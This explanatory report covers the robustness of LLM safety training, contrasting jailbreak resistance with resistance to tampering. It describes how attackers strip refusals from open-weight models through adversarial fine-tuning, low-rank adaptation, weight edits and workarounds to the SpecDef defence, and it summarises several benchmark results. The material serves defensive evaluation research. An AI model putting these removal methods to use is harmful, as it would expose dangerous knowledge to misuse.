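# Generalization robustness and tamper robustness: two properties of safety training

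## What safety training does and the two senses in which it can be robust

Safety training is the stage of building a large language model in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests and to behave as they intend. Developers, regulators and critics all ask whether safety training is robust, but they can mean two different things. Generalization robustness means that safe behaviour holds on inputs unlike those in the training data, and tamper robustness means that it survives changes to the model itself. The two properties require different tests, yet people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about the other.

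### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine how the model responds to any input. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the network's activations, the values it computes while processing a text, change with the input.

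Training means adjusting the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI research by an international group of experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model's task is mostly to predict the next fragment of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the prediction is wrong. The network develops internal features, which are patterns learned from the data rather than written by programmers, and these let it process text it has never met before. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information, including dangerous information unless the developer filtered it out, but has not yet been trained in how to respond to requests.

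Developers then post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it sample requests paired with the replies they want, and adjust its weights to make such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own replies, and the training procedure rewards those that match human preferences and penalises those that do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harm. Its samples include requests for help committing fraud or making a poison, for example, and the reply developers want is a refusal.

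A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to provide what was requested, with or without an explanation or a safer alternative. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may well still have the relevant knowledge in its weights, and a user who gets past the refusal can then obtain it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described training models to refuse as the primary safeguard against malicious use. They proposed unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, partly because an unlearned model has less to reveal if someone bypasses its refusals.

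Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on much less data. Developers use it to install safe behaviour, and anyone else with access to the weights can use it to change that behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the network's weight matrices (a rectangular table of weights), the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices and only B and A are trained. The rank r, the number of columns in B and of rows in A, sets how thin they are. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while at r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. When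 Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices at that rank, the file recording the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add BA into W₀, so that the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

Access to the weights depends on how the developer released the model. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters are available for download and local use. With a hosted model, users send inputs to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, although some developers sell a service that fine-tunes a copy of the model for customers. Developers also use filters to block harmful inputs and outputs on hosted models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable such filters on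 an open-weight model, which leaves only whatever safety the developer has put into the weights.

### Generalization robustness and tamper robustness

Generalization robustness is the degree to which safe behaviour holds across inputs, including unfamiliar and hostile ones, while the weights stay fixed. For example, a customer might ask a bank's chatbot, in misspelt Swahili, for help getting into a relative's account. If that sentence was not in the training data and the model still declines, as it would decline the same request in standard English, then its refusals have generalized to that input.

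The customer in this case was not trying to get round the refusal. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a rare language, a new topic or an unusually long document, can turn up in normal use without anyone intending to make the model behave unsafely. An input attack, or jailbreak, is an input chosen to make a model with unchanged weights behave unsafely. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, formalises it as a transformation in which the attacker starts from a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and rewrites it until the model complies. A model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 odd phrasings does very well with ordinary customers, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to find only the one that works.

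Tamper robustness is how hard it is to change a model's weights so that it stops behaving safely but remains useful. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on several years of harmless appointment letters to make it better at writing them. If the model still refuses dangerous requests afterwards, its safety training has survived that particular change.

Tamper robustness is defined by how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, because a yes-or-no definition would be of little use. Anyone who has the weights and enough data and computing power can eventually train the model to do almost anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim of tamper-resistance research as raising the effort of removing a safeguard from a few steps of fine-tuning to something closer to retraining the model. That effort can be measured in fine-tuning steps, training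 examples, money or skill, and removing a safeguard can take a lot of one but little of another.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for open-weight models, distinguishes accidental from deliberate tampering by intent. In accidental tampering, a developer adapts a model for an honest purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. The clinic's letters are an example of this benign fine-tuning. Accidental tampering does not require training; for example, *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, among the routine changes that may threaten safe behaviour. In deliberate tampering, someone sets out to remove the safeguards, through adversarial fine-tuning on harmful examples or by editing the weights directly. They can try many variants and keep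 the one that works best.

Whether an attack counts as an input attack or as tampering depends on what the attacker changes. Some attackers use a full copy of the weights only to calculate a more effective prompt. Xu and colleagues count this as a jailbreak because the model that answers is the one the developer released. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classes changes to a model's internal activations as tampering even when the weights stay the same, and Hossain and colleagues follow this classification.

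### How researchers measure the two properties

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack. Researchers apply the attack to each request in a set, and a judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, decides whether each reply fulfils the request. If 30 of 200 replies do, the rate is 15%. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares the reply with the original request, because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the rewritten prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

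The rate is easy to compute but can easily be misread. Xu and colleagues point out that it does not show whether an attack works again on a second run, or on another model. It also depends on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that automated judges define success differently, so one may count a reply as a successful attack when another does not, and two papers can report different rates for the same attack on the same model.

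Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a finer grade. Many judges of the time counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, although a model may fail to refuse and still produce nothing of use to the person asking. Their grader, itself a language model, marks whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale of one to five that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT score is

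(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal therefore scores 0, whatever else it contains. A reply that complies and gets full marks for specificity (1) and middling marks for conviction (0.5) scores 0.75, while one that complies in gibberish also scores 0. The grade thus measures both willingness and ability. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* still places it among the judges that agree well with human labels.

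Testers also use both measures for tampering. They modify the model, send it undisguised harmful requests, and grade the replies. A StrongREJECT score of 0.8 may therefore measure either generalization robustness or tamper robustness, and readers can tell which only from the description of the attack.

Neither measure is much help when the safeguard is a model's lack of knowledge rather than its refusal to answer. For this, researchers use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. (Their paper reports 4,157 questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the public dataset as 3,668.) Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, the question-writers left out the most sensitive material and asked about precursors, neighbours and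 components of dangerous knowledge. The test is therefore a proxy. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

A tampering test has to check that the model stays useful, because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it complies with every harmful request but gives no real help. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as successfully tampered only if it complies more with unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. They try many settings of each attack and report the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lower the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This measures damage at a given level of effort, as a proxy for the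 cost in the definition of tamper robustness.

Defences need the same check, because a model that gives everyone empty answers never assists a criminal, before or after tampering. Che and colleagues' unlearning score accounts for this. It is the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the gap between the original accuracy and random guessing. If unlearning takes a model from 75% to 35% on WMDP-Bio and lowers its general ability by 10 points, the score is (40 − 10) / (75 − 25), or 0.6. A model that fell to the level of guessing on WMDP-Bio and lost no general ability would score 1.

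A good result in any of these tests is only limited evidence of robustness. Che and colleagues observe that testing with inputs can only set a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since nobody can search all possible inputs. There are more strings of twenty tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) than particles in the known universe. Similarly, a safeguard that withstood every tampering attack in a test may still fail against an untested attack, possibly one that requires fewer resources.

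### One premise, two readings

The dispute over robustness begins with the idea that post-training, which includes safety training, builds few new mechanisms in a model and mostly redirects or reweights circuits (groups of units that jointly perform some function) that formed in pretraining. Many researchers infer this, which is called mechanism reuse, because post-training uses little data and computing power compared with pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also notes that post-training often changes the weights only modestly.

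This idea is related to the well-known superficial alignment hypothesis. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that alignment training mainly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core capabilities intact; a version specific to safety attributes the gains to small reorientations of the model's decision directions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. It restates the hypothesis as the claim that, for many tasks, access to a pretrained model drastically reduces this length. On this account, post-training makes the abilities acquired in pretraining easy to reach.

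The premise may be only partly true. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accepts that some refusal behaviour looks modular in the models researchers have examined. But it warns against concluding that all safety is a filter added at the end, or that training always leaves reasoning circuits untouched.

If the premise is correct, there is a case that safety training is robust. During pretraining, the model processed accounts of burglary, fraud and poisoning in dozens of languages and many registers, and formed features that respond to them. Safety training then only has to link those features to refusal. A modest number of English examples could lead the model to refuse a request in misspelt Swahili for help breaking into an account, because the feature for breaking into an account does not depend on English. On this view, the breadth reading, safety training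 is robust because it inherits the coverage of pretraining.

The thin-change reading leads to the opposite conclusion, that safety training is not robust. If safety training adds little, an attacker has little to undo. The dangerous knowledge and the ability to comply remain in the weights, and a short course of further training can weaken the link to refusal while leaving the rest of the model intact. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes this view, calling safety behaviour from fine-tuning shallow and easily reversed once the weights are available. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects researchers' reasons for calling safety training "shallow": it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, it relies on a small fraction of the model's neurons, and it can depend on a single direction in the activations, the refusal direction.

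*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) disputes that safety training is so easily removed, arguing that it can persist through later training for helpfulness. This claim covers only one kind of benign fine-tuning, and it leaves open what happens when someone trains the model specifically to remove its safeguards.

The breadth reading is about what happens when the input changes and the weights do not, while the thin-change reading is about what happens when the weights change. Both could be true of the same model, just as one valve can cut off the water to every flat in a building and anyone who reaches it can turn it back. The two readings look contradictory when shortened to "safety training is robust" and "safety training is not robust".

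The two properties are easy to confuse because the literature uses "robustness" for both. Xu and colleagues, who write about jailbreaks and assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model, say that defences based on fine-tuning offer a "fundamental and durable form of robustness". For models with public weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls safeguards robust only if they survive adversarial fine-tuning. These are different tests, but a reader could mistake them for a single test that the same kind of training both passes and fails. *Aligned but Fragile* discusses jailbreaks, fine-tuning and quantization together as threats to the robustness of safety alignment. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) is more careful and lists making a behaviour generalize and making it robust to later training as separate goals. "Shallow"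 is ambiguous in a similar way. It may describe a small change to the weights or a narrow range of inputs on which the model behaves safely, and a small change to the weights can affect behaviour on a wide range of inputs.

The central question is whether safety training that reuses a pretrained model's mechanisms can both have wide coverage and be easy to remove. Answering it requires evidence on whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated across models and defences, whether one internal mechanism could account for both, and which kind is needed against each type of threat.

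## What the definitions imply: whether one property entails the other

Neither property entails the other, except in one extreme case. If removing a safeguard took at least as many resources as training a new model, the safeguard would also need some resistance to jailbreaks. Most of the argument follows from the definitions, so they have to be exact.

### Formal definitions

Let w stand for a model's weights and X for a set of harmful requests, each in a particular wording. The harm h(w, x) is 1 if the model gives a harmful reply to input x, and 0 if it does not. Generalization robustness has an average form and a worst-case form, both with w fixed:

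average form = 1 − the mean of h(w, x) over X

worst-case form = 1 − the maximum of h(w, x) over X

The average and worst-case forms can differ greatly. Suppose testers write ten versions of each of 200 requests, and for 30 of the requests exactly one version gets a harmful reply. The harm rate over all 2,000 inputs is 1.5%, so the average form is 98.5%, while the worst-case form is 0. The attack success rate, which averages over requests using the most successful version of each, is 15%.

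For tamper robustness, let Δ be a change to the weights and c(Δ) its cost. H is the average harm rate on undisguised harmful requests, and U is a score for usefulness. Then

T(w) = the least c(Δ) for which H(w + Δ) ≥ τ and U(w) − U(w + Δ) ≤ ε

The tester chooses the harm threshold τ and the permitted loss of usefulness ε. If τ is 80% and ε is 5 points, T is the least effort needed to change the model so that it complies with 80% of requests and loses no more than 5 points of usefulness.

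Published definitions measure the same quantity in different ways. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) fixes the attacker's budget, for example at 500 fine-tuning steps, and calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety stays high under a broad range of strong attacks within that budget. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) instead fixes the outcome and counts the training steps needed to reach it.

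These definitions suggest why neither property entails the other. Generalization robustness describes behaviour at w, whereas T describes how far someone must move from w before behaviour changes, and the behaviour at w does not determine that distance.

Measuring robustness to accidental damage requires an averaged version of T. *Aligned but Fragile* measures how much a model's loss on safety data rises, on average, when random noise disturbs the weights. If no weight change up to a certain size causes harm, random noise of that size cannot either. But a model can survive noise or quantization and still be easy to tamper with on purpose. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/90,000 of its length along any given direction, so noise would have to be about 90,000 times longer to go as far in a harmful direction as a change aimed that way.

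### Why tamper robustness is never absolute

The definition permits a Δ that replaces every weight with those of a new model trained without safeguards. T therefore cannot exceed the resources needed to train such a model, however good the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing power used in pretraining, since anyone who could do so might as well train their own model. Rosati and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the existing one by training another model on its outputs.

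Generalization robustness has no such ceiling. A model that refuses every request scores 100% even in the worst case, though it is useless.

### A toy model

A simple model, invented for this report, shows that a network can have one property without the other. Suppose a network contains detectors, each of which fires on some share of the possible phrasings of a harmful request. Each detector triggers refusal through its own single weight, and the network refuses if any detector fires. To remove the safeguard entirely, an attacker must set all of these weights to zero.

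| Detectors | Phrasings each detector covers | Phrasings refused | Weights to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Ten | 6%, without overlap | 60% | 10 |
| Ten | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| One | 60% | 60% | 1 |

All four combinations of wide or narrow coverage and easy or hard removal exist, so neither property determines the other. Coverage depends on which phrasings the detectors together respond to, and how hard removal is depends on how many separate routes lead to refusal.

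The result also depends on the threshold τ. Ten detectors that each cover a different 6% of phrasings let 40% through from the start. Each weight the attacker removes adds another 6 points, so five changes raise the share to 70%. If each of the ten detectors covers every phrasing, the first nine changes have no effect and the tenth removes the whole safeguard.

If all ten detectors instead feed one common unit, which triggers refusal through a single weight, coverage stays the same, but one change is again enough to remove the safeguard. The number of changes needed depends on whichever step between the detectors and the refusal has the fewest connections, and adding detectors before that step does not increase it. In real models, the refusal direction may be a shared step of this kind.

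However, the number of weights changed is only a rough measure of an attacker's effort. An attacker who edits weights by hand has to find the right one among billions, and finding it may take far more work than changing it. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights at every step, so removing ten detectors may take hardly more steps than removing one. The number also depends on what counts as one change. Ten weights that lead into the same refusal unit form one row of a matrix, and erasing that row is a single rank-one change, the smallest kind of update that low-rank adaptation can make.

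The size of the weight change is not a reliable measure either. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a study of image classifiers, notes that in networks with a common type of unit, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Yet this rescaling alters how large a weight change the network can withstand. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derived bounds on the margin, the amount by which one output leads another. If every weight in the final layer changes by at most e, the margin moves by at most 2e times the sum of the activations entering that layer. Suppose that refusal leads compliance by 6 and that the final layer receives ten activations of 3, which sum to 30. Weight changes of 0.1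 can then eliminate the lead. If the activations are ten times smaller and the final weights ten times larger, the outputs are the same, but eliminating the lead takes weight changes of 1. Measuring the money, computing time or skill that tampering requires avoids this problem, although these are harder to calculate.

### Same outputs, different cost

Two large language models can also give identical outputs but differ in how hard they are to fine-tune. SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, takes a few weight matrices and multiplies some of their largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) by a large number, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. The model computes the same function as before, so by definition its generalization robustness is unchanged.

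In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, harmful fine-tuning pushed the unprotected version past a harm score of 60% after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the training settings. When the model was protected with a multiplier of one million, every fine-tuning run broke down at about the tenth step, leaving a damaged model that rarely gave harmful replies. On general benchmarks, the protected models scored within about a point of the original.

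This contrast holds only for people who fine-tune in the ordinary way. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who notices the extra layers can merge them back into the original layers. Since T is set by the easiest attack available, SpecDef adds little to T against an expert, though it could prevent an honest developer from removing safeguards by accident. It would also prevent that developer from fine-tuning the model at all, because it obstructs training on every kind of data.

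### How far a defence can raise the cost

Rosati and colleagues went on to ask whether any defence of this type could hold against an expert. Their starting point is a standard result about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. In their version, the number of steps required is of the order of

(L × D / g)²

Here L measures how sharply the loss surface curves, D is the distance from the starting weights to a point where training settles, and g is how flat the surface must be before training counts as finished. Increasing D to require more steps is unpromising because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker's training run in a poor solution is also unpromising, because such traps are rare and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase L, which is what SpecDef does.

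They next prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the data and the network's components, a defender can raise this curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so the attacker knows what to target. Their final theorem is that an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce the inflated singular values to their k-th root. For example, tripling the model's size reduces a millionfold increase to a hundredfold one. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to k, while the defender has to raise the multiplier to the k-th power to keep up.

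Experiments on a small model with 360 million weights before the defence agreed with the theorem. Undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times larger when the multiplier was 100,000, 6 times larger at one million and 10 times larger at ten million. A model 10 times larger is an obstacle to someone with a single cheap graphics card, but not to a state or a company. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training cannot give security against well-resourced attackers.

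The theorems limit how much extra effort a defence can impose on an attacker by slowing training. They do not rule out safeguards that work in other ways, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, and they do not show that tamper robustness must be low. The upper limit on tamper robustness is the effort of training a new model, which is far above the limit for defences that slow training.

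### The case for a single property

The toy model treats inputs and weights as different kinds of thing, but a neural network layer multiplies them together, and it is impossible to tell from the result alone which of the two someone changed.

Take a layer with weight matrix W and input x. Shifting the input by d gives

W(x + d) = Wx + Wd

Now leave the input alone and add the matrix W d xᵀ / |x|² to the weights. Here xᵀ is x written as a row, and |x| is its length. Since xᵀx = |x|², the result is

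(W + W d xᵀ / |x|²) x = Wx + Wd

The two outputs are identical. The added matrix has rank one, and its size relative to W is no greater than the size of d relative to x. So whenever a small shift in the layer's input produces a harmful reply, an equally small change to the weights produces the same reply. Therefore, if no small weight change could make the model answer a request, no small shift in the input to that layer could either.

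A similar result holds for the main building block of language models. In a transformer, an attention layer mixes information from the surrounding text into the vector for each token, and a small network then processes that vector. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a rank-one change to the small network's first weight matrix can replace part of the surrounding text and leave the output exactly the same. Their formula has the form given above, where d is the difference that the deleted text made to the attention layer's output. They study how models learn from examples in a prompt, but one can infer from their theorem that a jailbreak is a temporary edit to the weights, which lasts as long as the attacker's text stays in the prompt. Their experiments used small transformers trained on linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics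 of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem but leaves models trained on language to future work.

Experiments on image classifiers also offer some support. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* examined adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to mislead it. One such network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of new ones. This gap tended to be smaller when the network's performance was less sensitive to shifts in its weights. When the researchers also trained networks to withstand the worst small shifts in their weights, the networks became more robust to altered images.

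That result suggests, but does not establish, that the two kinds of robustness are a single property. Stopping training early produced the networks least sensitive to weight shifts, but not the networks most robust on new images. The weight shifts were also small changes to a trained network, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a language model can change its weights much more.

### Where the equivalence stops

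The matrix W d xᵀ / |x|² contains x, so it is made for one particular input. On a different input y, the same weight change adds

W d × (x · y) / |x|²

where x · y measures how far the two inputs point the same way. If they are at right angles, the change has no effect on y, and if they point in opposite directions, it pushes the output the wrong way. An edit that reproduces one jailbreak on one request may therefore do nothing for the next request.

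The main difference between the two kinds of attack is that someone attacking through inputs can choose a new d for every request and discard it afterwards, while someone who tampers has to choose one Δ, which then acts on every request, including harmless ones. The definition of T tests Δ on all of these requests through H and U. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* makes the same distinction, describing an altered image as a worst case for one example and altered weights as a worst case for the whole model.

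The equivalence is also weaker in the opposite direction, because a weight change can produce an output that no input to the layer could produce with the old weights. Even where a suitable input vector exists, the attacker can enter only text, and there may be no text that produces it. A model could therefore resist every possible prompt and still comply after one small weight edit, like the network in the toy model with a single detector that covers everything.

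The gap between the two narrows when many harmful requests have something in common. If the same shift d worked on every request, adding Wd to the layer's bias (a fixed term that it adds to every output) would reproduce the attack permanently. If harmful requests only share a component in the model's activations, a single rank-one change targeting that component could affect all of them. Safety training that relies on such a component could cover many requests for the same reason that it is easy to remove. Determining whether real models are built this way would require examining their internals, not just the algebra.

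### The exception at the extreme

If a jailbreak works on every harmful request, an attacker could use it to collect a large set of harmful replies and then train the original model, or another of similar ability, on them. T is then at most the combined cost of collecting the replies and training on them, which may be far less than the cost of pretraining. A developer who wants T to approach the cost of a new model must therefore also prevent cheap jailbreaks that work on every harmful request. Rosati and colleagues mention both distillation and attacks through inputs as weaknesses of open-weight models that their work does not address, but the link between them is this report's inference from the definition of T.

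The requirement is weak. It does not apply to a jailbreak that works on only a few requests, since the replies would make a poor training set. A safeguard could also take moderate effort to remove, say a few thousand steps of fine-tuning, in a model that anyone can jailbreak. But such a safeguard would protect very little, because an attacker who can already get harmful replies does not need to change the model's weights.

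### The claim that the two go together

Even if neither property entails the other, they might tend to occur together in practice. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper on an internet forum, argues that tamper resistance correlates with stronger refusal, in response to the argument that making models refuse more reliably is pointless when attackers can strip out the refusals by fine-tuning or editing the weights. It cites two defences as evidence. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that safeguards survive them. Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), according to the post, disperses refusal across the model's parameters.

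The post's reasoning does not support the correlation, though it is right that tamper resistance is worth pursuing. Dispersing refusal is like replacing the toy model's common unit with ten separate routes. This makes refusal harder to remove but does not extend it to any new phrasing. If ReFAT also improves resistance to jailbreaks, something else about the training must be the cause. A commenter on the post observed that its account of how people bypass safeguards left out jailbreaks.

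The results for TAR show the opposite. Tamirisa and colleagues tested five models on a standard set of jailbreaks, before and after fine-tuning attacks. Before tampering, the TAR model had the highest attack success rate of the five, 31.4%, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary refusal-trained model it came from. After tampering, TAR had the lowest rate, 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful content, had the lowest rate before tampering, 1.4%, and the highest afterwards, 84.8%.

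The post's statement that TAR lowers attack success rates is therefore true only of models that someone has already tampered with. Tamirisa and colleagues did not design TAR to resist jailbreaks, and they suggest combining it with a defence such as circuit breaking. The five models show that a defence can improve one of the two properties while making the other worse. However, five models, not all built on the same base model, are too few to show that the properties generally conflict.

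## Surveys across models: whether the two scores move together and change with size

Surveys that apply the same attacks to many models give better evidence on whether generalization robustness and tamper robustness usually occur together. If they do, the models that best withstand hostile inputs should also be the hardest to tamper with. Che and colleagues tested this most directly, using both input attacks and tampering on every model in their study. They found a link between the results of input attacks and those of mild tampering, but deliberate fine-tuning defeated almost every model, including those that input attacks hardly affected.

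### Sixty-five versions of one model

All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight evenly spaced copies during each method's training, 64 in total, and added a TAR model that its developers had published. They then attacked all 65 models in eleven ways and recorded how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

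Five of the eleven were input attacks. Four searched automatically for text that raised the score, and the fifth was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Each attack had to use the same text for every question, so that a rise in accuracy would come from recovered knowledge rather than from text that pushed the model towards a particular answer.

The six tampering attacks ranged from mild to severe. Two altered the model's activations, one pruned its least important weights, and one fine-tuned it on harmless text. The remaining two adversarially fine-tuned it on biology papers, one through low-rank adaptation and the other by updating all the weights.

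The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the version from each method that had the highest unlearning score. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the model's conversation.

| Method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
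| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking held accuracy to 28% under the best input attack, just above guessing, but tampering brought it back to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone who does not know the subject, allowed higher accuracy under both kinds of attack. TAR was the only method that kept accuracy low under both, but its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that its output was often not fluent. Its unlearning score was 0.09, compared with 0.96 for circuit breaking. Tamper robustness requires the model to remain useful, so TAR's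 36% accuracy is weak evidence of it.

Tampering also took less computation than searching for inputs. The automated input attacks needed between 630 and 25,600 forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network on a text). The researchers say their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, although the settings in their appendix go up to 50. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

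The table gives little sign that the two kinds of resistance go together. The correlation between its two "after attack" columns, calculated for this report, is 0.26 across the eight methods and zero without TAR. Using the rise from each model's starting accuracy instead gives a correlation of about 0.3 without TAR. With so few methods, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero.

### Evidence for a link

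The evidence for a link comes from the full set of 65 models. Che and colleagues arranged their results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and applied principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying patterns, called components, that together reproduce most of the differences in a set of data. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, so that broken models and models that had forgotten very little would count for less. Three components explained 89% of the variation, whereas about eleven would have been needed if each of the eleven attacks had exposed an unrelated weakness. The researchers infer that different attacks work through related mechanisms.

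They also compared the attacks one by one. Models that were vulnerable to input attacks also tended to be vulnerable to pruning, benign fine-tuning and changes to their activations. When the researchers grouped the attacks by how similar their results were, pruning and benign fine-tuning clustered near the gradient-free input attacks. One possible explanation is that some safeguards are generally brittle, so almost any disturbance to the prompt or the weights brings back part of the knowledge.

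Tampering results also helped to predict how a model would do against the strongest input attack. The researchers fitted regressions to the results for all but one of the unlearning methods, then tested the predictions on the remaining method. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The researchers argue that this modest gain probably understates the value of tampering tests, because their input attacks were similar enough to be easy to predict from one another, and future attacks may be less similar. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well input attacks did on average.

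### Evidence for separation

Adversarial fine-tuning fits this pattern less well. The component that explained the most variation separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Correlations among the input attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while those involving tampering were more varied and generally weaker. Even the two fine-tuning attacks correlated less with each other than input attacks did with activation attacks.

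Adversarial fine-tuning therefore seems to differ from everything else tested, including other changes to the weights. This roughly fits the algebra of a single layer, where a small shift in the input and a small change to the weights can have the same effect. Pruning and a little training on harmless text disturb the model without targeting the safeguard, whereas adversarial fine-tuning targets it and moves the weights further in the attacker's direction with every step.

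The three components are also weaker evidence of a single property than the figure of 89% suggests, because three are enough to capture two unrelated properties. The figure shows that the eleven attacks measure fewer than eleven separate properties, but not whether they measure one or two.

### An upper estimate and a shared trait

Che and colleagues also compared the strength of the attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. They then tested an input attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and kept it hidden from the researchers responsible for the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, though pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated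 with the institute's attack.

They therefore recommend fine-tuning as a cautious test even for hosted models whose users cannot access the weights. If fine-tuning cannot extract a piece of knowledge, a prompt nobody has thought of yet probably cannot either.

That argument treats fine-tuning success as an upper estimate of the success of input attacks on the same model. This doesn't imply that the two measure one trait, which would mean that both tests rank models in a similar order. Suppose fine-tuning has a 70% success rate on each of ten models, while the success rate of input attacks ranges from 25% to 60%. Fine-tuning then gives an upper estimate for all ten models, but it can't show which one resists input attacks best. The estimate can also be very loose. For circuit breaking, it was 66% when the best input attack reached 28%.

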